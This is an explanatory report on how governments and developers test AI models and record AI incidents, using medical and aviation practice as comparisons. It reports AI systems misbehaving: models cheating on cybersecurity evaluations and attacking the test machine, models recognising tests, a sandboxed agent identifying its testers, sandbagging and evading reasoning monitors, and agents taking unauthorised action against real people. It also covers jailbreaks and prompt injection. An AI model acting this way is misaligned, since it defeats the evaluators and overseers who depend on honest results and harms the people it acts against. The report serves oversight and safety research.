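# Government programmes for testing AI systems and recording adverse incidents

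## What public testing and incident reporting are for

Governments can find out how artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail in two ways. They can test a system, looking for failures under conditions the tester chooses, or they can collect and record reports of failures that have already happened. Aviation authorities, drug regulators and nuclear inspectorates were doing both long before governments applied either method to AI, and most proposals for AI borrow from them.

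Testers control the conditions of a test. They know how many questions the system received, can repeat them on a newer version, and can do all this before the public uses the system. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that assessments before release cover anticipated failures in controlled settings, while real use brings deliberate attacks, unplanned uses and behaviour that nobody foresaw.

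Incident records come from real use, so they can contain failures that no tester thought of. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts among the main benefits of reporting that regulators can learn of dangers they hadn't listed beforehand. But by the time an incident is recorded, someone has often been harmed. A count of incidents also doesn't give a failure rate, which requires dividing the count by exposure, the amount the system was used. Twenty wrong answers is one in 50 if the system handled a thousand consultations, but one in 500,000 if it handled ten million.

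Testing and incident reporting can improve each other. An image-recognition system in China once led to a woman being publicly shamed for jaywalking after it detected her picture on the side of a bus. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, uses the case to show that a self-driving car engineer who finds a record of such an incident knows to include pictures of people in safety tests.

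Testing and incident reporting are public work partly because governments can compel companies, which know far more about their own systems, to share information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) observes that public databases hold only what someone has published or volunteered, whereas developers have the full documentation and can examine the system itself. A government can require a company to hand over that information, compare it with reports from the company's rivals, and warn everyone else. Without such a requirement, officials may learn of a new kind of harm from the newspapers. Shaffer Shane made this complaint about the British government in *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

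Four public bodies matter most here. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models and writes guidance on testing. In November it opened a draft of such guidance for comment with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the British government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with no regulatory power over AI companies, publishes common definitions and runs a monitor that gathers reports of AI incidents from public sources.

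### Hazard, near miss, incident and harm

A hypothetical hospital gives its nurses a chatbot that answers questions about doses, with one limit, that no patient may receive more than the safe maximum on its advice. A child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) needs 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, or 200 milligrams. The chatbot treats the 44 as kilograms and answers 440 milligrams.

The confusion between pounds and kilograms is a hazard, a condition with the potential to cause harm. It is present in the system from the first day, even if nobody asks about a child. If a nurse doubts the 440-milligram dose and calls the pharmacist before giving it, that is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. If a nurse gives the dose, that is an incident, an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit that someone has set for it. It is still an incident if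 the child is unharmed. Harm is the injury that may follow, such as kidney damage.

Official vocabularies cut this story in different places. WHO's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020), a guide from the World Health Organization, asks whether the event reached the patient. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, who compared reporting systems in nine US industries, ask whether harm resulted, and count near misses as incidents too. OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for actual harm and puts everything short of it under "hazard". Applied to the chatbot, the three schemes give these labels:

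| Event | WHO | Wei and Heim | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault sits in the chatbot | Hazard | Hazard | Hazard |
| The nurse catches the wrong dose | Near miss | Near miss | Hazard |
| The child gets the dose and stays well | No-harm incident | Near miss | Hazard |
| The child gets the dose and falls ill | Harmful incident | Harm event | Incident |

In aviation, McGregor explains, a cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once is an "incident", but it becomes an "accident" if it burns someone. Two agencies that define "incident" differently can therefore publish counts that have almost nothing in common.

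Medicine can define incidents in relation to a patient. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Definitions* counts an incident even when a nurse hands over the wrong pill and the patient refuses it. Incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a goal, may have no equivalent of a patient. An agent that escapes its test environment can do something its operators had forbidden without injuring anyone, and a definition based only on harm would miss it.

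### From the test to the correction

After a chatbot harms a child, protecting the next one takes six steps. Someone has to test the chatbot, detect the failure, report it, investigate the cause, record the finding where others can see it, and correct the fault. The steps depend on one another, and experience in medicine gives a fair idea of what is lost when one fails.

If the supplier had tested the chatbot on thousands of dosing questions, all in kilograms, the test would have found no errors. Without any testing, errors would first be discovered when the chatbot was used for patients.

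Software can monitor an AI system's answers for signs of trouble, but it misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents. If a chatbot doubles the dose of a child's medicine, for example, the number looks ordinary. Unless someone connects the child's illness with the chatbot, the hospital will treat the illness but continue to use the chatbot.

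A hospital reporting system records an incident only if someone who notices it reports it. Studies that the WHO cites found that these systems pick up only 7–15% of adverse events, its term for incidents that do preventable harm. Underreporting hides individual cases and distorts the figures. Colorado's programme for hospital errors received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 a decade later, according to the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000). The increase surely came from more hospitals reporting rather than from hospitals becoming that much more dangerous.

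An incident report seldom explains much, and if nobody investigates, the stated cause is whatever the person filling in the form believed it to be. A hospital that reads only "Chatbot gave wrong dose" may just tell its nurses to be careful. Investigators would find the confusion of units, and perhaps also that the admission form has no box for the unit and that the night shift has no pharmacist to call. This search for underlying conditions is called root-cause analysis, and many institutions don't have time for it. WHO mentions one large English hospital whose staff file 30,000 reports a year.

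The finding then has to reach other organisations that use the same system. A second hospital with the same chatbot learns nothing from a file kept in the first hospital's safety office. The Institute of Medicine interviewed 13 US states that collected reports of medical errors and found that most handled them case by case. It found that few combined the reports to look for trends, because they lacked money and the reports were too uneven to compare. McGregor described the same problem in AI, where companies repeated one another's mistakes because they had no "collective memory".

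Correction is the hardest step, and advocates of reporting tend to take it for granted. The WHO guide's main author, Liam Donaldson, writes that health services began with the sensible idea that "we must learn from the things that go wrong" and came to believe that they inevitably would. The usual responses (a new guideline, a single training session, an alert to staff) have proved weak in other high-risk industries. In the chatbot's case, making the software refuse any weight without a unit is a much stronger correction than emailing nurses a reminder to check units. Adding pounds to the supplier's test questions also lets future testing check for the same error. Public reporting of AI failures has been weak at the correction step. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) found that several civil society groups accepted reports of AI incidents, but that nothing committed a government or a company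 to respond to them.

### Learning and accountability

People keep incident records for learning and for accountability. Learning means changing a system, and the work around it, so that a failure does not recur. Accountability means making those responsible answer for what happened, through penalties, compensation or public exposure. A single record could in principle serve both purposes, but the Institute of Medicine concluded that this is difficult in practice.

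To prevent another error like the 440-milligram dose, an investigator needs to know that the nurse was tired, had stopped checking the chatbot weeks earlier, and had seen it make the same mistake before. An investigator who wants to assign blame could use those same facts against the nurse. A nurse who expects to be blamed will give even the first investigator a short, careful statement, or none. This affects reports of near misses most, because nobody was hurt and the only person who knows can stay silent.

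McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that liability is the main reason AI companies have not shared incident data. If a company writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone, a claimant's lawyers would ask a court to make the company produce it. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This may well make products safer, but people whom those products have already hurt may never see the evidence.

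There is still a case for accountability, even though safety specialists dislike blame. The Institute of Medicine gave three grounds for compulsory reporting of the worst medical errors: it assures the public that someone investigates them, gives hospitals a reason to avoid them, and makes every hospital spend something on safety, so that careful hospitals do not lose out to careless ones. All three apply to AI companies competing to release models. Under a purely voluntary scheme, most reports would come from the firms that worry regulators least.

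The institute proposed two separate systems: a mandatory one for deaths and serious injuries, with public results, and a voluntary, confidential one for near misses and minor harm, whose reports would be legally protected from use in court. Wei and Heim found much the same division in the industries they studied. Few systems pursue both goals, because people are reluctant to report their own mistakes to a regulator that can fine them. The commission that accredits US hospitals ran into trouble when it tried to combine the two in the 1990s. It invited hospitals to report grave errors voluntarily, together with a root-cause analysis, which it promised to keep confidential and later destroy. But it could also put a hospital on a watch list if the analysis was unsatisfactory, and hospitals resisted, partly because they feared that anything they sent would lose its legal protection.

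Bommasani and colleagues favour combining mandatory reports from AI developers with voluntary ones from users, and note that the US cybersecurity agency CISA already takes both kinds through one web portal. The two kinds can share a portal as long as the law specifies who may read each and what they may do with it. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate institutions. It argues that without that separation, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

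The advice from medicine and aviation is very consistent, but it is based mostly on experience and comparison. WHO acknowledges that researchers have hardly studied how reporting systems produce learning.

### From a volunteer database to legal duties

The idea of an incident record for AI developed outside government. In late 2018 Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on what became the AI Incident Database, with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit funded by technology companies. He based it on the US aviation accident database and the CVE list, a public catalogue that numbers known software vulnerabilities. When he described the project in 2020, it held more than 1,000 reports, mostly press articles, and several often covered the same incident. Other collections followed, and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that the most prominent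 of them still drew mainly on the news and trade press.

Governments began to address AI incident reporting in 2023. That August, China issued rules requiring providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the authorities, and a US federal advisory committee recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine. The OECD launched its incidents monitor the same year and published its definitions in 2024, when the European Union adopted its AI Act, which includes a duty to report "serious incidents". In July 2025, Wei and Heim still identified only China and the EU as requiring incident reports for general-purpose AI.

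In the United States, incident reporting rules developed at the state level. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of reportable harms and widening it as evidence came in. Later that year California passed SB 53, which requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". New York adopted California's definition in the 2026 version of its law, the RAISE Act.

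In June 2026 members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill to define the competing terms and open a path to federal reporting. McGregor welcomed it that month but judged that the means to collect, analyse and share AI incident data at scale did not yet exist. McGregor also judged that eight years of work had not produced the network the database was meant to start, in which companies and governments would exchange records. McGregor now advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they have long experience collecting them and powerful companies have less reason to oppose this.

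## How governments test AI systems

UK AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A year later it joined its American counterpart in testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release, which is known as pre-deployment testing. Governments now test models after release as well, and since August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to do so without the company's consent.

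### From the agreement to the report

The British and US governments test unreleased models with the company's permission. CAISSI's job includes making "voluntary agreements" with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of their systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. UK AISI has similar arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. DeepLearning.AI's *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that when leading US companies agreed in 2026 to submit models before release, the administration did not disclose the details or what it would do about a bad result. TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group from several agencies that CAISSI oversees, does the testing.

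The agreement matters mostly for the access it gives. Ordinary customers reach a model through filters that block dangerous requests. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests with some of those filters off and the open internet available, because it wants to know what the model could do for someone who got past the filters. Even with this access, the institute couldn't see all of the reasoning that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote while working. Testers need no agreement for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

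Next, the testers choose which risks to look for. CAISI focuses on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and also checks foreign systems for backdoors. UK AISI examines many of the same risks and also studies how models influence people and whether they act against their operators' wishes. A hospital chatbot that confuses pounds with kilograms would probably fall outside both programmes. These priorities are defensible because a small staff should look first at what could do the most damage, but they leave most everyday failures to other regulators and to incident reports.

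Most of the testing is automated, using tasks that a computer can mark. To pass UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, the model has to break into a simulated system, then find and return a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. Longer tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which each successful step of an attack opens the way to the next.

A model's score depends heavily on the tools, instructions and computing power it is given. UK AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed how capable they appeared and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. In 2025, UK AISI and other governments' institutes, including Singapore's, ran a joint exercise on testing agents. The participants concentrated on methods rather than scores because earlier exercises had shown, as UK AISI put it, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

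Experts also attack the model's safeguards, which is called red-teaming. They look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems. Finding a jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, but not finding one is harder to interpret because it depends on how long the attackers tried.

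OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, states that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's internal tests. These attacks hide instructions in a web page or document for an agent to read. A persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, 300 attempts would give a 47% chance of at least one success. Attackers who learn from their failures would presumably do better. OpenAI uses a stricter measure for its tests against attackers who adapt over a conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

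Uplift studies test whether a model makes a person more capable than they would be with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Researchers randomly assign novices to two groups, give one group the model, set both the same task and compare the results. Without random assignment, the most motivated people might all end up in the group with the model.

Uplift studies need many participants. If 4 of 40 novices succeed without the model and 8 of 40 succeed with it, the success rate doubles, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points. The result is therefore consistent with either a large effect or none. Evaluators have no settled standard for these studies yet. CAISSI's draft guidance on them is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST.

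In field tests, researchers observe people using a model for their own purposes, or something close to them. UK AISI has studied how people use chatbots to find political information, how persuasive chatbots are in conversation, and how much they speed up common workplace tasks. Such studies can reveal what automated tasks miss, such as what people ask and whether they believe the answers. But they are slow, and it is hard to recruit members of the public while the model is still secret.

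Finally, the testers write up the results, and the developer decides what to do with them. It can retrain the model, strengthen its filters, delay the release or proceed without changes. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the power to order a change. OpenAI says it tests each new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, a practice software engineers call regression testing.

### Who can test, and when

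CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and took its present name between August and October 2026. President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The centre gained no new powers with the new name and still relies on voluntary agreements.

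CAISSI publishes less about American models than it once did. Its 2024 reports covered Claude and o1, but the models it has singled out for published assessments since 2025 are Chinese, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. American models appear in the Kimi K3 assessment only for comparison. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped releasing its reports. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might give it more weight. CAISSI has published since then, including the uplift draft that NIST announced on 24 November, but the public can't learn from guidance on methods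 how any particular model performed.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies until 1 August to set up a separate, classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

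The order does not oblige any company to take part, and one clause bars reading it as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. The testing provisions cover only cyber capabilities. They give NIST a consulting role, do not mention CAISSI under any of its names, and provide for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" rather than with the public. There is a good case for classifying a test that would otherwise tell criminals which attacks work, but classification also prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the test.

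Some of the companies have asked for more. In June OpenAI proposed a compulsory evaluation before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the proposal clause by clause. Under the plan, the government's evaluators could not block a release, and if they missed a deadline the company could go ahead. The paper concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. It also points out that there is no agreed way to measure two of the risks OpenAI wants evaluated, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Anthropic proposed a regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. In September, however, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

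UK AISI also depends on companies' consent, but it publishes results for American models by name. In April 2026 it reported on the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute also gives away much of its testing software. Companies may like this voluntary arrangement because they get expert testing from a body that does not regulate them. A company that disliked its results could presumably stop cooperating.

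The EU AI Office has had legal power over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model when the documents it has requested do not show whether the provider is complying with the law, or when it is investigating systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A warning from the office's panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation for systemic risks. The office may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface or to its source code. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

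The Act doesn't require approval before release, so companies still do the first round of testing. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them under standardised protocols. The EU therefore has the strongest powers of the three, but it is likely to use them later in a model's life, once there is some reason for concern.

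| Programme | Must the company take part? | When testing happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | No | Before release by agreement, and after release | Guidance on methods, and assessments mainly of Chinese models |
| NSA process under the June order | No | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The benchmarks are classified, and the order does not require publication |
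| UK AISI | No | Before and after release | Selected results for named models, methods and software |
| EU AI Office | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | When documents fall short or a systemic risk needs investigation | Article 92 does not require publication |

### Two evaluations from July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the model's weights by 27 July. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. UK AISI and CAISSI, then called CAISI, tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the deadline.

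The testers first used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each one into a working exploit. The model earns marks for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to the last and most serious stage, running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage in 41 attempts, while the most capable models reached it in 20 of 41 on average.

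The second test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest models completed it in six or seven out of ten.

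The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, and their test results support this. But they tested the American models with safeguards switched off, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. American companies sell their models with safeguards on, so the gap between the tools available to a criminal may be much smaller. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers had deliberately included. From the one complete attack, the testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended businesses on its own if told to and given a way in.

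UK AISI's other July study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, re-examined the institute's cybersecurity tests to see how often models broke the rules to get the flag. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer running the test. A second language model read the full record of each run and marked any cheating it found. Staff had refined this monitor against examples they had identified by hand, but it can still miss cases, so its counts are minimums.

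The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models tried to cheat in between 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4, 67 of 475 runs). With 475 runs, chance alone could move GPT-5.4's figure by about three percentage points either way. More capable models did not cheat more often, and the institute suspects that training methods matter more than ability. Asking the models afterwards didn't help much, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

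Undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Before publishing any capability results, UK AISI's staff read the test records by hand, which is slow. As far as they know, no published results include successful cheating. The institute says cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent evaluator.

### What a clean result rules out

Testers often want to show that a failure does not happen. Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians usually ask which value of p would make that chance 5%:

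(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs. After 300 clean runs, testers can rule out failure rates above 1%, but not lower rates.

That may be good enough for a system that a few people use. It isn't for one with ten million uses a day:

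| Clean runs in the test | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, with ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

If an AI system is run 10 million times a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs would happen about 100 times a day. A test of 300 runs would have only a 0.3% chance of catching it even once. Testers would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate that high with 95% confidence.

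The same arithmetic applies to the Kimi K3 results. No successes in 41 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar vulnerabilities. One success in ten on the simulated network is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. The testers called their assessment preliminary, which is appropriate given such wide ranges.

The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Even if the hospital chatbot's supplier completed 300,000 runs in kilograms without an error, it would not learn whether the chatbot handles pounds correctly. Repeating one question many times with slightly different wording has a similar problem, because the answers tend to be right or wrong together. NIST AI 800-3, CAISI's guidance on this, argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results.

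Testers can partly avoid the need for very large samples by looking where failures are likely. OpenAI builds one of its test sets from difficult conversations in which its existing models gave poor answers. A few hundred such cases may reveal more failures than a million ordinary ones. But the results don't give the failure rate in ordinary use, and OpenAI warns that the errors on this set are not representative of it. A tester with a limited budget therefore has to choose between finding rare failures and estimating how often they occur.

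### Models that recognise a test

More runs don't help if the model behaves differently during tests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. If a model breaks its limits once in every hundred real tasks but never when it recognises a test, 300,000 clean runs will produce an upper bound on its failure rate that is far below the true rate.

Models can find many clues about who is testing them. In April 2026 UK AISI reported an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted software. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

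OpenAI found related behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. The company uses "metagaming" to describe a model reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored instead of just doing the task. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the model could escape detection by the systems that read its reasoning. It was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write down anything incriminating. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it is inclined to do. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

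The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real work. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. In it, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is much better evidence than a few hundred artificial puzzles. But six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised it to stress that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still happen as often as once in 18,000, or more than 500 times a day at ten million daily uses. This assumes that the model did not recognise the simulation.

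Cheating exaggerates a model's abilities, while sandbagging hides them. A tester who sees only the final score can't tell whether either has happened. Reading the full record of a run helps for now, but it will help less if models keep writing down less of what they are doing.

### Results that go out of date

A test result applies to one version of a model, and versions change quickly. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute published the result on 30 October, eleven weeks after GLM-5.3 came out.

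In July 2026, UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A reassuring result about open-weight models is therefore likely to last only about half a year, after which anyone may be able to download a model that can do what today's most capable protected models can.

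A developer can change the product around a model without changing the model. OpenAI published the Astra system card on 3 September and by 29 September had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works continuously has more opportunities to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question at a time, and a test of the chatbot covers few of them. People who download open weights can alter the model itself. UK AISI found in October that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but one that might not survive further training by a user.

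### Testing after release

All of this makes a strong case for continuing to test a model after release. Real use provides more uses to examine than a laboratory can, without artificial conditions that the model might recognise. A service with ten million uses a day reaches 300,000 in about 43 minutes. Partly for this reason, OpenAI now monitors every use of Astra in which the model operates tools. CAISSI's NIST AI 800-4 reviews current methods of monitoring after release and the problems with them.

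However, a monitor has to decide what counts as a failure in real use without the right answers that a tester has. Suppose a monitor catches all 100 of the daily failures in the example above but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless uses. Its reviewers will receive about 10,000 false alarms a day along with the 100 real ones. Such monitoring is good at finding failures that are common or easy to recognise, but much weaker at finding a wrong dose that looks plausible.

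Testers can also turn incidents into new tests. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's own cybersecurity tests, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. By 28 September the institute had run simulations to see whether GPT-6 Astra, a different developer's model, would attempt the same kind of attack. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Turning incidents into tests is probably the best answer to the complaint that tests cover only what their designers anticipated, but it works only if someone records the incident in enough detail to reproduce it.

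Deciding how much of a test to publish is harder. Taylor (2026), who set up the American centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind their abilities, and calls for standardised testing tools that are open to everyone. Public tests let outsiders verify a result, but they also let developers train their models on the questions. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of six AI developers to compare public tests with private ones. Keeping the questions secret brought scores closer to users' actual satisfaction on most tests but widened the gap on a few. As Dave and colleagues acknowledge, the simulation suggests possibilities rather than proving them, but it does count against the idea that secrecy always makes a test more accurate.

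Publishing the test methods but withholding the questions seems a sensible compromise. OpenAI similarly keeps some automated attackers out of training and uses them only for testing. Keeping the questions secret is harder when tests are based on incidents, because any developer can infer from a detailed public account of a failure what the next test is likely to contain. The developer can then fix the underlying fault or train the model to pass that one case, and the test scores may look the same either way.

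## Aviation: accident investigation and confidential reports

Aviation authorities learn about failures through three channels. Independent investigators examine accidents. Airlines, airports and their staff must report certain dangerous events that fell short of an accident. Anyone who works in or around aircraft can also send a confidential report about something that worried them. Each channel has its own rules about who must provide information and what can happen to them afterwards.

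### Investigating accidents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets common rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to its founding convention. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's country, may each send a representative. If a Brazilian-built jet belonging to a Polish airline crashed in Spain, Spain would lead, and Brazil and Poland would have a right to take part.

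In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads accident investigations. Congress has charged this independent agency with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. An aircraft's operator must notify the board immediately after an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, and must preserve the wreckage and recorders until investigators take them over. Airliners carry one recorder for cockpit sounds and another for data such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls.

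The board then admits "parties" to the investigation, typically the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, takes part by right. The parties supply engineers who know the aircraft, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. A manufacturer has a conflict of interest when it helps examine its own part, because it may later be sued over it. The parties therefore help establish the facts and may propose findings, but only the board's members decide the "probable cause".

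Federal law bars litigants from using the board's final report as evidence in a suit for damages. This bar does not cover the investigators' factual reports, so a claimant's lawyer can still use wreckage measurements and hire an expert to argue about the cause. The board may publish a transcript of the relevant cockpit conversation but not the recording. Annex 13 also protects witness statements and cockpit recordings, unless a national authority decides that the case for disclosure outweighs the likely damage to future investigations.

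NTSB investigations lead to recommendations, which the board can't enforce. It can issue them before an investigation ends, and it tracks each one until it closes the file, which NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* says usually takes several years. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, an old and undated article, gave the board's own success rate as almost 82% of more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967. That is high for a body that can't compel anyone to act, but the rate counts a corrected chart the same as new equipment for every airliner. Expensive recommendations often take longer. Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* describes critical improvements that were delayed for years by costs and competing priorities.

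A recent example is the collision near Washington on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter struck an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport and 67 people died. Six weeks later, the NTSB reported that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. Commercial aircraft made 944,179 takeoffs and landings there in the same period, or 62 for every close encounter. The NTSB found this pattern in flight data that existed before the accident, but nobody had acted on it.

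The final report followed in January 2026, with 75 findings and 50 recommendations. One concerned equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft are broadcasting. In the board's simulations, it would have alerted the crews up to 59 seconds before impact, according to AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations*. The FAA and the Army agreed to close the helicopter route, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026). But the Senate and the House had passed different bills, as Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* explains, and in July the board's chair was still asking for action on many of the safety gaps. Homendy (2026) insisted in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that preventing another collision would take all 50 recommendations.

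### Events that staff must report

Most dangerous events in aviation do not end in an accident, so accident investigators do not look into them. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires captains, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers, ground handlers and people in certain other jobs to report such events. A companion regulation lists the reportable events, which include near collisions and smoke in the cabin.

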